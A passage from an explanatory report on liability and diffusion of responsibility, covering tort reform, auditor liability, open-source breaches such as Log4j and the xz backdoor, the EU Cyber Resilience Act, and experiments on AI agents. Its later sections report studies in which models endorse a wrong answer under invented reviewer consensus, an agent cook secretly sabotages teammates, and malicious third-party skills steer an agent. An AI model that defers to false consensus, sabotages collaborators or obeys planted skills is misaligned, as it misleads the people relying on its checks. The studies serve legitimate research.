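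Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and noted that research on tort reform rarely deals with this problem. It could matter for the study of accidental deaths, where the effect appeared to grow over time. In the simple example, the problem hides a real benefit. A straight-line state trend fitted to the years before and after a reform can also include part of the reform's gradual effect. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 2.8 per cent.

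### Births and heart patients

Medicine tests the rich-defendant explanation more directly, because the hospital is usually the rich party and the doctor's work leaves a record. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. When states limited joint and several liability, doctors performed fewer Caesarean sections and induced or sped up labour less often, and mothers had fewer complications. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect.

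On their account, a cap on damages reduces what a careless doctor can owe for a mistake, while limiting joint liability ties a doctor's liability more closely to the doctor's own care and less to other people's mistakes. Doctors earn about twice as much from a Caesarean as from a normal delivery, so doctors with less to fear from lawsuits may perform more Caesareans in borderline cases.

Insurance pays nearly all malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium usually depends on specialty and location rather than on past claims. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors fear lawsuits mainly because they take time, cause distress and damage reputations. Hospitals can search a national database of every payment made on a doctor's behalf. If Currie and MacLeod are right, being named in a lawsuit can make a doctor more careful even when someone else pays. This fits the claim by Carvell and colleagues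 that reform works by bringing more parties into court.

The timing of the changes also supports the view that the reforms had a real effect. Courts in some states struck down reforms as unconstitutional, so Currie and MacLeod could observe what happened when reforms ended as well as when they began. A new reform applied only to later cases, and it had no effect before its start date. When a court struck one down, however, the old rule applied again to cases that had begun under the reform. Doctors who expected this had reason to change their behaviour in advance, and Currie and MacLeod found that they did. Among complications, reform reduced only those that doctors could prevent.

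The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a similar finding by Iizuka, who used hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Limiting joint and several liability reduced preventable complications, while capping punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, increased them.

Caesarean rates are harder to interpret. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018), in *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform*, note that patients sue far more often over a delayed or missed Caesarean than over an unnecessary one, so doctors may perform many Caesareans to avoid a lawsuit. In their analysis of the same years, caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced the rate among mothers who had started prenatal care on time and increased it among those who started late or had none. The fall in preventable complications is better evidence of greater care,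 because a lower Caesarean rate could also mean that doctors were less afraid of being sued.

Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, found fewer malpractice payments each year in states that limited joint and several liability. One might expect more payments if reform brings more doctors into court. Doctors may have injured fewer patients, or patients may have found it less worthwhile to sue.

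The best-known study of tort reform, Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), adds little evidence in either direction. It followed elderly heart patients treated in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly limited liability, such as damage caps, reduced medical spending by 5 to 9 per cent without substantially affecting deaths or complications. The study put limits on joint and several liability in a separate group of "indirect" reforms. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod say it found that this group reduced deaths, but Currie and MacLeod had earlier described the study as finding no significant effect on health.

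Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude in their review that limits on joint and several liability appear to improve the quality of some medical care other than diagnosis and obstetrics. They draw few conclusions about reforms other than caps on damages for pain and suffering, and they call this one only a "possible exception" to the general lack of clear evidence.

### Auditors after 1995

In accidents and medicine, the evidence for reform rests on poorer or less exposed parties becoming more careful. Auditors, by contrast, are often the rich defendants. When a company collapses after publishing false accounts, it may have no money left to compensate its shareholders, but they can sue the accounting firm that approved the accounts.

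In December 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto. The act replaced joint and several liability with proportionate liability in private lawsuits under federal securities law, except for defendants who had knowingly broken the law. An auditor that was merely careless no longer had to expect to pay a bankrupt client's share. If the rich-defendant explanation is right, auditors should have become less careful.

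*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) tested this with 694 financially stressed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001. Auditors who doubt that a company can stay in business are supposed to say so in a going-concern opinion in their report. After the Act, auditors were significantly less likely to have given this warning before a bankruptcy. The change was largest among the Big 6, then the world's largest accounting firms, which had the most money to lose in a lawsuit.

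Fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse audits. A nervous auditor might warn about too many companies, and Journal of Accountancy (2001) noted that false alarms also damage auditors' reputations. A sample of only bankrupt companies can show how often auditors failed to warn, but not how many needless warnings they stopped giving about companies that survived.

Evidence from company accounts points more clearly to a loss of care. Accountants use accruals to record income and costs before money changes hands, and managers can exaggerate them to make profits look better. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be and treat the remainder, called abnormal accruals, as a sign of manipulation. Lee and Mande (2003) found that abnormal accruals rose after the Act among clients of the largest accounting firms but not among clients of smaller ones.

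Boone, Khurana and Raman (2011), in *Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals*, point out that the Act affected every company in the country at once. With no unreformed state for comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. They therefore compared clients by their risk of leading to a lawsuit against their auditor, using 67 lawsuits and a comparison group of companies from 1989 to 2007.

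Cause and effect can run both ways in that comparison. Fear of a lawsuit can make an auditor stricter, which reduces abnormal accruals, but abnormal accruals can also lead to lawsuits. Boone and colleagues estimated the two effects together and found both. Auditors allowed less manipulation when the risk of a lawsuit was higher, and the Act reduced that risk. The study found no separate effect of the Act on accruals, which suggests that it affected accruals by making lawsuits less likely.

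Audit quality probably fell somewhat, at least among the largest firms. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found that lawsuits against auditors became rarer after the Act and that courts dismissed more of them. Their tests indicated that better audits could not account for the whole decline.

The effect of proportionate liability alone is much harder to determine. FindLaw's *The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* lists several other changes, including limits on damages, protection for companies' forecasts and stricter requirements for what shareholders must allege and prove. These all made suing anyone harder or less profitable. The Act also wrote into law auditors' duties to report on a company's survival and added new rules on disclosing fraud, which should have encouraged care.

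In 1994, in a case involving the Central Bank of Denver, the Supreme Court had already reduced auditors' exposure by ending private lawsuits against those who merely "aid and abet" securities fraud. The ruling prompted a hearing, published as U.S. Senate's *Abandonment of the Private Right of Action for Aiding and Abetting* (1994). Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, note that the federal securities regulator also dated the change in auditors' legal situation to 1994. The auditor studies are therefore good evidence that a rich defendant becomes less careful when lawsuits become less of a threat, but weak evidence about the effect of the rule for dividing damages.

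### When the rich party supervises the others

After reform, accidental deaths and preventable complications in childbirth seem to have fallen, while company accounts seem to have become less reliable. Both results fit the idea that proportionate liability makes rich parties less careful and other parties more careful. The outcomes may differ because the rich party in the accounting case is the auditor, whose job is to catch other people's errors and fraud, so more of them get through when the auditor is less careful. The Act also did little to make dishonest managers more careful, because people who knowingly broke the law remained jointly liable.

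*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* similarly argues that joint and several liability in construction generally works better when one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with its subcontractors. Proportionate liability may be better when the parties act independently.

An agent chain can include both kinds of relationship. A travel firm that chooses its tools in advance can test them and refuse to use a careless provider, much as a contractor can dismiss a subcontractor, and it has a reason to do so if it must pay for the provider's mistakes. But if its agent picks an unknown tool during a task, the firm has little chance to supervise the tool's provider. Making the firm pay for the whole loss may then mainly protect the provider from the consequences of its own carelessness, unless the firm responds by limiting which tools its agent may use.

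## Open-source software breaches: Equifax, Log4j, xz and a recent attack on AI tooling

Software firms have built on strangers' work for decades. Most of their products contain open-source components, code that anyone may read, change and use for free, and volunteers maintain many of them. Like the travel firm whose agent picks an unknown tool, a firm that uses an open-source component has no contract with the people who made it, and may not even know that the component is in its product.

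Open-source licences usually rule out liability in advance. Under the Apache licence, for example, contributors provide their code "as is", without any warranty. They aren't liable for damage it causes unless they have agreed to be or the law requires it, as it may if they acted deliberately. This protects the people who write the code but not the companies that use it, which still owe their customers whatever their contracts and the law require. The lessons a breach can offer about accountability therefore depend on who in the chain owed anything to the people at risk.

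### A warning to 400 people

Equifax, one of the three largest American credit-reporting agencies, collects people's financial histories and sells them to lenders. In 2017 attackers stole personal data about at least 145.5 million Americans from the company. *Data Protection* (2018), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), bases its account of the breach mostly on what Equifax officials told GAO's auditors.

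The attackers got in through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. Equifax had built it with Apache Struts, an open-source framework for web applications. On 8 March 2017, a US government security team publicised a serious flaw in Struts that its volunteer maintainers had already fixed. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw on the dispute site and confirmed they could run commands there. Attackers began taking data on 13 May and continued for about 76 days.

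Once the fix and the warning were out, Equifax was responsible for acting on them, and it had a legal duty to protect the data. As GAO explains, a federal rule required financial firms, including credit-reporting agencies, to run a comprehensive security programme. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that rule but typically can't act until there has been an incident.

Equifax's security team e-mailed the warning to more than 400 staff and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. The e-mail resembles Paola's request for lecture slides, but it went to many more people. Diffusion of responsibility could explain what followed, since each reader could have assumed that somebody else ran Struts.

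The evidence fits a missed warning better than diffusion of responsibility, which requires people to know about a problem and leave it to others. Equifax officials told GAO that the mailing list was out of date, so the people who would have installed the fix never received the warning. Diffusion may have played a part in one lapse that a later Senate investigation found. A developer who knew that Equifax used Struts was not on the list, but the developer's manager was, and did not pass the warning on. The manager may have assumed that the developer already had it, or may have missed one e-mail among many.

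A week after the warning, Equifax also scanned its network for the flaw. This second check didn't depend on anyone reading an e-mail, but it missed the dispute site. If it had found the flaw there, Equifax would have had about eight weeks to install the fix before the theft began.

Either check could have prevented the theft, but both failed. Diffusion of responsibility explains at most part of the first failure. It doesn't explain the second at all, because sending the warning to 400 people had no effect on how the scanner worked. The scan may have made people less careful afterwards, though, because its clean result gave anyone still wondering about Struts a reason to stop looking.

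Other safeguards had failed too. Equifax's device for inspecting network traffic couldn't read encrypted traffic because a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks renewed the certificate and then noticed signs of an intrusion. By then the attackers had moved from the dispute site's three databases to 48 others, using passwords that Equifax had left unencrypted.

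The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, called the breach "entirely preventable". According to Carrier Management (2018), an insurance trade publication, the staff also found that Equifax lacked clear "lines of authority" for digital security. Diffusion of responsibility may have done more damage through these unclear lines of authority than among the recipients of the e-mail, because it could explain why nobody kept the mailing list and the certificate up to date.

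Equifax dismissed a senior executive, one of the hundreds of people who received the warning, for failing to forward it. The executive told House investigators that it made no sense to expect someone so senior to pass every alert to staff several layers below. Thompson hoped to avoid this kind of after-the-fact blame by naming the responsible person beforehand.

In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least 575 million dollars to settle claims by regulators, states and consumers, or about 4 dollars for each person affected. No other firm shared the bill. But if the breach cost people more than 4 dollars each on average, Equifax did not bear the full loss.

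### A component that firms did not know they had

Log4j is an open-source component that programs use to record their own activity. A flaw in it that became public in late 2021 could let attackers take control of a vast number of computers. The most thorough account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to study major incidents, and this was its first investigation.

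The flaw dated from July 2013, when someone outside the project submitted code for a new data-lookup feature to Log4j's volunteers. The volunteers reviewed the code and accepted it the next day. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found the problem, but that the volunteers had no resources for one. The project's developers said automated testing would have missed it.

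Nobody reported the flaw for more than eight years. In that time Log4j became part of thousands of products, and by December 2021 almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on it. Researchers publicly warned about the underlying look-up technology in 2015 and 2016. Many people could have examined Log4j's code, but few had a reason to, so it did not get the scrutiny that the programmer Eric Raymond had in mind when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

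Suppose that an expert audit would have cost 50,000 dollars, and that the flaw would cost each of 7,000 users 1,000 dollars on average. The audit would save users 7 million dollars in total, but no single user would spend 50,000 dollars to save 1,000. This is the dilution Dillbary describes, except that no court has to divide the loss, because it already falls on thousands of separate users. One US government department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the actual emergency, about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

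Many users could not have made even this calculation, because they didn't know they had Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that it was often buried inside other components, and the volunteers had no list of who used it. In December 2021 the Google engineers James Wetter and Nicky Ringland examined the affected packages in the main public repository for Java, the language Log4j is written in. More than 80 per cent of them relied on Log4j indirectly, through other packages. A firm that has never heard of a component is not consciously relying on others to check it, so diffusion in the psychological sense can't explain its inaction.

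An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found the flaw and reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. The volunteers released a fix on 10 December, sooner than planned, because details had begun to appear online. Neither the engineer nor the volunteers had any obligation to Log4j's users. Chinese rules require companies to tell the government about flaws in their own products within two days, and Alibaba told it about this flaw only on 13 December. News outlets reported that a ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba as a penalty. The Board could not confirm the reason, but worried that punishing Alibaba would discourage others from reporting flaws to those who can fix them.

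The neglect seems to have caused less harm than experts feared. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, although it warned that many organisations kept no records of attacks through Log4j. Vulnerable copies may remain in use for a decade or more.

The Board declined to blame anyone. It attributed the risk partly to open-source projects' dependence on volunteers who have no dedicated security staff. It recommended, among other things, that companies pay for work on the components they use and that the National Academy of Sciences study incentives for secure software, including changes to liability.

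### A second maintainer who was the attacker

xz Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the story begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan started to send in improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attackers, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin reminded people that xz was an "unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) explained, could then add code without going through Collin.

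In early 2024 Jia Tan released two versions of xz that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran them. Collin has said on the project's website that Jia Tan created and signed both.

The companies and volunteers who assemble versions of Linux could have examined the new releases before including them, and so could anyone who installed them. None of these parties had a contract with Collin. They would have had to examine the files that Jia Tan had packaged for release, because part of the backdoor was missing from the public code.

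Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, before it had reached most Linux users. He noticed that logging in to some test systems took an unusual amount of processing power. In his public message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that he first suspected a problem with one version of Linux and then traced it to xz itself.

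Freund stepped in although nobody had given him the job, whereas Austin concluded that people need a prior promise before they will do so. A possible reason for the difference is that a very large number of people use xz, while Austin's students were each alone with a stranger's belongings. Suppose that 100,000 people had installed the bad version early, and each had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of noticing something odd and tracing it to xz. The chance that at least one would do so is about 86 per cent.

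Log4j had far more users, and its flaw survived for eight years, perhaps because it did nothing until somebody attacked it. The backdoor in xz caused a symptom that someone could run into during ordinary work. Ginzburg's model of quick and long searches predicts this kind of result.

The xz attack also supports Sagan's warning that a new guard might be working with the attackers. A second maintainer makes a project safer if both have to approve each release. On xz, either one could publish alone, so adding a second maintainer doubled the number of people who could betray the project but added no required check.

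### A security check that let the attackers in

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through a single interface, and many AI agents depend on it. Developers install it from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

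LiteLLM's maintainers said that neither version had come through their normal release process. They believed the attackers had stolen the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, another firm's security scanner, which LiteLLM ran automatically when building its software. Attackers had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier.

The chain ran from the maker of the scanner, Trivy, to LiteLLM, to PyPI's operators, to the developers of tools that use LiteLLM and finally to their users. Both Trivy and LiteLLM are free to use under licences that rule out liability. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, noticed the attack when his computer ran out of memory. A mistake in the malicious code had made it start more and more copies of itself. A plug-in for an AI coding assistant had installed LiteLLM on McMahon's computer without his choosing it. PyPI blocked the package within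 hours.

The maintainers said that the attack did not affect people who ran their ready-made server image, because the image used fixed versions of its components instead of fetching the latest ones. Any developer in the chain could have taken the same precaution, and no one else's precaution would have protected them. A firm can free-ride here only by installing new versions late, say after a week, and relying on others to install them first and discover what is wrong. Security companies also scan new packages, but if every user waited, fewer malicious versions would be discovered the way this one was, on McMahon's computer.

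Agents can also load third-party tools while they work. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a popular open-source agent that people can extend with "skills" written by strangers. A malicious skill can influence what the agent does with its owner's files and accounts. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) look at AI supply chains more broadly and list dispersed responsibility among the ways they cause harm. They also argue that these chains lack the back-ups and clear divisions that help people isolate a fault in other industries. Neither paper measures how careful the firms are.

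### Nobody liable is different from everybody liable

None of the four breaches involved several firms that each expected to be held accountable for all of the harm, so they provide little evidence about whether such a rule makes parties less careful. In the Log4j, xz and AI tooling breaches, most of the people who could have prevented the breach had no legal duty to those at risk. If they took too little care, that is what one would expect of people who bear none of the loss. Equifax did have a legal duty, but it was the only party in its case that did.

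In these cases, a legal duty was also a poor guide to who took care.

| Party | Legal duty to the people at risk | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Struts volunteers | None | Fixed the flaw before the attack |
| Equifax | Federal data-security rules | Left the flaw open for more than four months |
| Log4j volunteers | None | Accepted the flawed feature, then fixed it 16 days after the report |
| Alibaba's engineer | None to Log4j's users | Found and reported the flaw |
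| Freund | None | Traced the xz backdoor to its source |

The table doesn't show that liability makes people careless. Breaches become famous because something went wrong, and the table includes the volunteers because they noticed a problem. It leaves out the many users who never looked and the companies that fixed Struts promptly because they were afraid of being sued.

The Log4j emergency offers better evidence about liability. In January 2022 the FTC warned that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that this warning led to many repairs, although companies were already hurrying to fix their systems. No company could leave this work to others, because each had to find and replace its own copies of Log4j. A similar threat might have done much less to make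 any of them pay for an audit in 2013 that would have protected everyone.

Making volunteers liable would probably have backfired, because Collin was giving his work away and could have stopped. It also would not have deterred Jia Tan, who cannot be made to pay damages because their real identity is still unknown.

After the attack on xz, two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that the burden should not fall on a single maintainer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they believe companies that use open-source software must contribute money or developers' time. But when an appeal is addressed to every company, each can easily leave it to the others. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* argues that a liability framework would ultimately give companies a reason to support the projects they use.

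### The EU makes manufacturers answer for components

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act became law in 2024. It requires manufacturers, meaning those who sell software or connected devices under their own name, to exercise due diligence over every component they take from others, including free ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. Authorities can fine a manufacturer that breaks these rules up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

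Volunteers who don't sell their software are largely exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use, like the Apache Software Foundation, have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy, and do not face fines. The fines don't compensate anyone. Other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover compensation.

The Act comes closer to holding every party accountable than what happened in any of the four breaches. If 7,000 products contain the same component, the manufacturer of each product must exercise due diligence over it. Whether each manufacturer checks the component or leaves that to the others depends on what due diligence requires. The Act's preamble suggests verifying that a component receives regular security updates and has no publicly known flaws, and perhaps running further security tests. xz would have passed the first two checks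 in March 2024, when the attacker was supplying its updates. The second check would have missed the Log4j flaw for the eight years before it became publicly known.

Further tests might have found more, but they are expensive, and manufacturers still have a reason to let others pay for them. In the example of the 50,000-dollar audit, suppose that full liability for customers' losses raises each manufacturer's expected cost from 1,000 dollars to 5,000. Each manufacturer still won't pay for the audit, because it ignores the benefit to the other 6,999. Varian's remedy of charging the party that can prevent failures most cheaply may not work here, because that party may be a volunteer with no money.

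The Act partly addresses the problem by allowing the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that assess an open-source component's security once, so that many manufacturers can rely on the result. This would avoid thousands of duplicate checks, but a flaw that the assessors missed would get past all the manufacturers that relied on them.

Manufacturers must also keep a list of their products' components. Not knowing which software contained Log4j slowed the response to it, and these lists should help with that, but the law only requires them to cover top-level components. By Wetter and Ringland's count, a list limited to those would have shown Log4j in fewer than one in five of the affected packages. It would probably also have left out LiteLLM in a product that used it only through a plug-in.

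These duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reporting duty covers flaws in components and applies to products that were already on the market.

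An emergency like Log4j would now produce reports from many manufacturers about the same flaw, giving authorities a better idea of who was affected. But the deadline starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, so a company that never looks for attacks has nothing to report. While the Act was being negotiated, security experts also objected that telling governments about unfixed flaws could help spies or criminals who got the reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board had the same worry about China's two-day rule, though the EU's duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

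It is too early to know whether the Act makes manufacturers more careful. The reporting duty has been in force for less than three months and the duty to check components has not begun, so any change in care so far would have to come from companies preparing early. Even later, the number of reports will be a poor measure of care, because it could rise if attacks become more common or if manufacturers start looking for them. A better test would compare, before and after December 2027, how quickly manufacturers replace flawed components and whether they pay for audits of components they share with competitors.

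The Act may also not cover many agent chains. It covers products and the online services they need to work, but generally not services that people use only through a website. If the travel firm sold an app containing its booking agent, it would probably be responsible for the open-source code inside, but probably not if it offered the same agent only on its website.

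## Experiments with AI agents that check one another

In the travel case, the payments firm may have no employee who compares names before a transfer. Firms increasingly leave such checks to AI agents, and an agent pays no damages. A court award can make an agent more careful only if someone at the firm chooses a different model, rewrites the agent's instructions or blocks every payment that lacks a completed check. A full-loss rule gives the firm more reason to make such changes, but the firm also has to know how its agent behaves when other agents are involved.

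The effect of other checkers on carefulness is easier to test in AI agents than in staff. A firm can run the same agent through thousands of test payments, with and without other checkers, and compare the results. Researchers have begun to run such experiments.

### Reviewers who agree on a wrong answer

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find an identification number in a computer system's records. The models had to link three facts scattered among a few hundred words of irrelevant log entries. Every prompt began with a wrong number, presented as a preliminary guess.

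Some prompts mentioned no other models. In others, Shehata and Li wrote that one, two, three or five named AI models would review the answer and correct any errors. They invented these reviewers, so no other model took part. A single reviewer had no stated opinion, but groups of two or more had supposedly agreed that the wrong number was right.

The prompts came in 25 versions, which differed in the number, names and order of the reviewers. Each model answered every version with 100 background texts from each of three benchmarks, for a total of 22,500 runs. The texts were questions for general assistants (GAIA), software bug reports (SWE-bench) and long conversations (Multi-Challenge). The models did not have to solve the benchmarks' own problems. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

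| Model and background text | No reviewers | One, no opinion | Two who agree | Three who agree | Five who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

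Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed the wrong number only once in 7,500 runs. It found the right number only about half the time with the Multi-Challenge texts, so its score could have fallen, but the reviewers changed it by no more than two percentage points. A payments firm's choice of model could therefore make its checks much more or less reliable. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

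Most of the drop in accuracy that Shehata and Li call a bystander effect looks more like conformity, which means giving an answer because everyone else has given it. The women in the seizure experiment did not know what the other listeners were doing, whereas Shehata and Li told the model that the reviewers were unanimous. In the runs with one silent reviewer, they told the model that someone else would catch its errors but gave it no opinion to copy, so those runs come closer to testing diffusion of responsibility. In eight of the nine combinations, that reviewer changed accuracy by at most four points. Shehata and Li also conclude that the supposed agreement caused the collapse, rather than the mere presence of a reviewer.

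The exception is GPT-5.4 with the Multi-Challenge texts, where one silent reviewer reduced accuracy from 98 to 25 per cent. The model endorsed the wrong number in only 7 per cent of those runs and mostly failed to give the right one. Only this result resembles loafing, and it depended on the reviewer's name. Accuracy was 10 per cent when the reviewer was Claude and 37 per cent when it was another GPT-5.4.

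For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy was lowest with two reviewers and then partly recovered as the group grew in five of the six combinations. This also counts against diffusion as the main cause, because diffusion should make accuracy keep falling. The models' written reasoning is further evidence of conformity. With two reviewers and the SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 still did most of the work that a loafer would skip. It scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing evidence for the right number, compared with 4.9 without reviewers, yet it endorsed the wrong number in 74 per cent of the runs with two reviewers.

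The experiment can't rule out diffusion of responsibility in larger groups, because no prompt described several reviewers who had not yet given an opinion. No prompt described a single reviewer who endorsed the wrong number either, so going from one reviewer to two always changed both the size of the group and its opinion.

The distinction affects which remedy a firm should use. If the payments agent is conforming to the travel agent's verdict, the firm should hide that verdict until the payments agent has finished its own check, much as blind second checks kept up human inspectors' effort. Telling the payments agent that it alone is responsible might not help, since it may already be doing the check and then discarding the result.

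Real reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer because they make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in debates between language models. The correlation between agents was 0.56 to 0.85, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in published data on human groups. By a standard formula, *n* agents with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Five agents in a debate would be equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.5 independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna say this is not social loafing. Each agent may work as hard as it would alone and still add little, because it makes the same mistakes as the others.

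### Telling agents that they share responsibility

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested more directly whether shared responsibility makes agents less watchful. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods at a shop. Each reported on its step and could raise an alarm. In half the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one step, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted an earlier one.

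Some instructions made each agent individually responsible for flagging problems, while others described this responsibility as shared. Every version gave the agents the same duty to report and the same rules about blame, so only the description of responsibility changed. The six steps belonged to one, three or six firms. Arslan ran the whole experiment with both GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 57,600 runs per model.

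Before collecting the data, Arslan publicly registered a prediction that sharing responsibility would do more damage as the number of firms grew, but the results did not support this. The experiment measured how much more often agents raised an alarm over defective goods than over sound ones. The estimated effect of adding firms was less than two percentage points for both models and could easily be chance.

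In an analysis that Arslan had not planned, individual responsibility did seem to help a little. It made the agents better at telling defective goods from sound ones, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini improved about as much with one firm as with six, but almost all of its improvement came from the most emphatic of three wordings, which told each agent that the responsibility was "yours alone". When similar wording was about documentation instead of responsibility, the individual version made both models slightly worse.

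These results give some support to assigning a check to a particular agent, as Moriarty's beach experiment did for assigning one to a particular person. They don't support the idea that agents in a chain check less carefully because more firms own parts of it. However, both models were fairly small, and a sentence in a prompt is not the same as liability. A firm that feared a large bill could do far more than reword a prompt, such as having ordinary software compare the quantities.

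Agents built to behave like people can show a bystander effect. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated the seizure experiment with agents designed to imitate human feelings and thoughts, and found that they helped less when there were more bystanders. The experiment is famous, so the underlying model had probably learned about it in training. The result is therefore better evidence that the imitation works than that a payments agent would behave the same way.

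### Language models in the volunteer's dilemma

*Coopshift* tested seven families of small models that anyone can download, having three copies of the same model play the volunteer's dilemma for 200 rounds. It compared the version of each model trained only to predict text with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

With the last forty rounds visible, the initial models volunteered 81 per cent of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, and the final versions 46 per cent. When volunteering cost seven-eighths of the benefit, the rates were 70 and 34 per cent. The training that makes a model useful as an agent may therefore also make it less likely to do a job that another agent could do.

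The models also responded weakly to the cost of volunteering. The equation for the volunteer's dilemma predicts that three players who care only about their own payoffs, play once and use the same strategy will each volunteer 65 per cent of the time at the low cost and 6 per cent at the high cost. The final versions volunteered less often than predicted at the low cost and far more often at the high cost. But repeated play allows other strategies. Three players who take turns perfectly would each volunteer a third of the time at any cost, and we can't tell from the average rates whether the models did this.

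If larger models respond as weakly, a firm would gain little by telling its agent how much a missed fraud would cost, and would do better to require the check.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) varied the size of the group, which *Coopshift* did not, and tested nine leading models in groups of three to ten. The models made public promises before they acted, and their lying rate in the volunteer's dilemma stayed between 35 and 41 per cent, with no trend as groups grew. But the lying rate measures honesty rather than willingness to volunteer, so a model that volunteered less often in a large group would not count as lying if it announced this truthfully.

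A payments agent shouldn't skip its own check just because the travel agent has promised to run one. It needs evidence that the travel agent ran it, such as the account holder's name as the bank returned it.

Results from human games may be a poor guide to what agents will do. In a public-goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a pool that benefits everyone, and people usually contribute less as the rounds go on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of eleven models. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount. Most of the models started at about the same level as people, so a single-round test would have missed the difference.

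### When one agent works against the others

Agents in a simulated kitchen were quick to speak up, unlike the bystanders in the seizure experiment. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) describes games in which four copies of GPT-5.4 mini exchanged messages while making as many soups as they could in three minutes. In three-quarters of the 720 games, one cook had secret instructions to cause trouble. It promised one thing and did another, took over other cooks' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places.

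The other cooks named the culprit in 88 to 97 per cent of games, depending on the kind of trouble. They named the culprit and described the problem in the same message much less often. They did so in 61 per cent of games with broken promises but only 31 per cent of games with misplaced ingredients, where the harm appeared several steps after its cause. Production clearly recovered only in games with broken promises. Heo and colleagues had fixed the culprit's behaviour so that complaints could not change it, and the others had to reorganise their own work.

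Heo and colleagues also tried stronger instructions telling the cooks to identify whoever was causing a problem and confront them directly. These instructions raised production from 2.7 to 4.8 soups when a cook was misplacing ingredients, but cut it from 8 soups to 5 in healthy teams. The cooks in those teams treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault and interrupted one another to say so.

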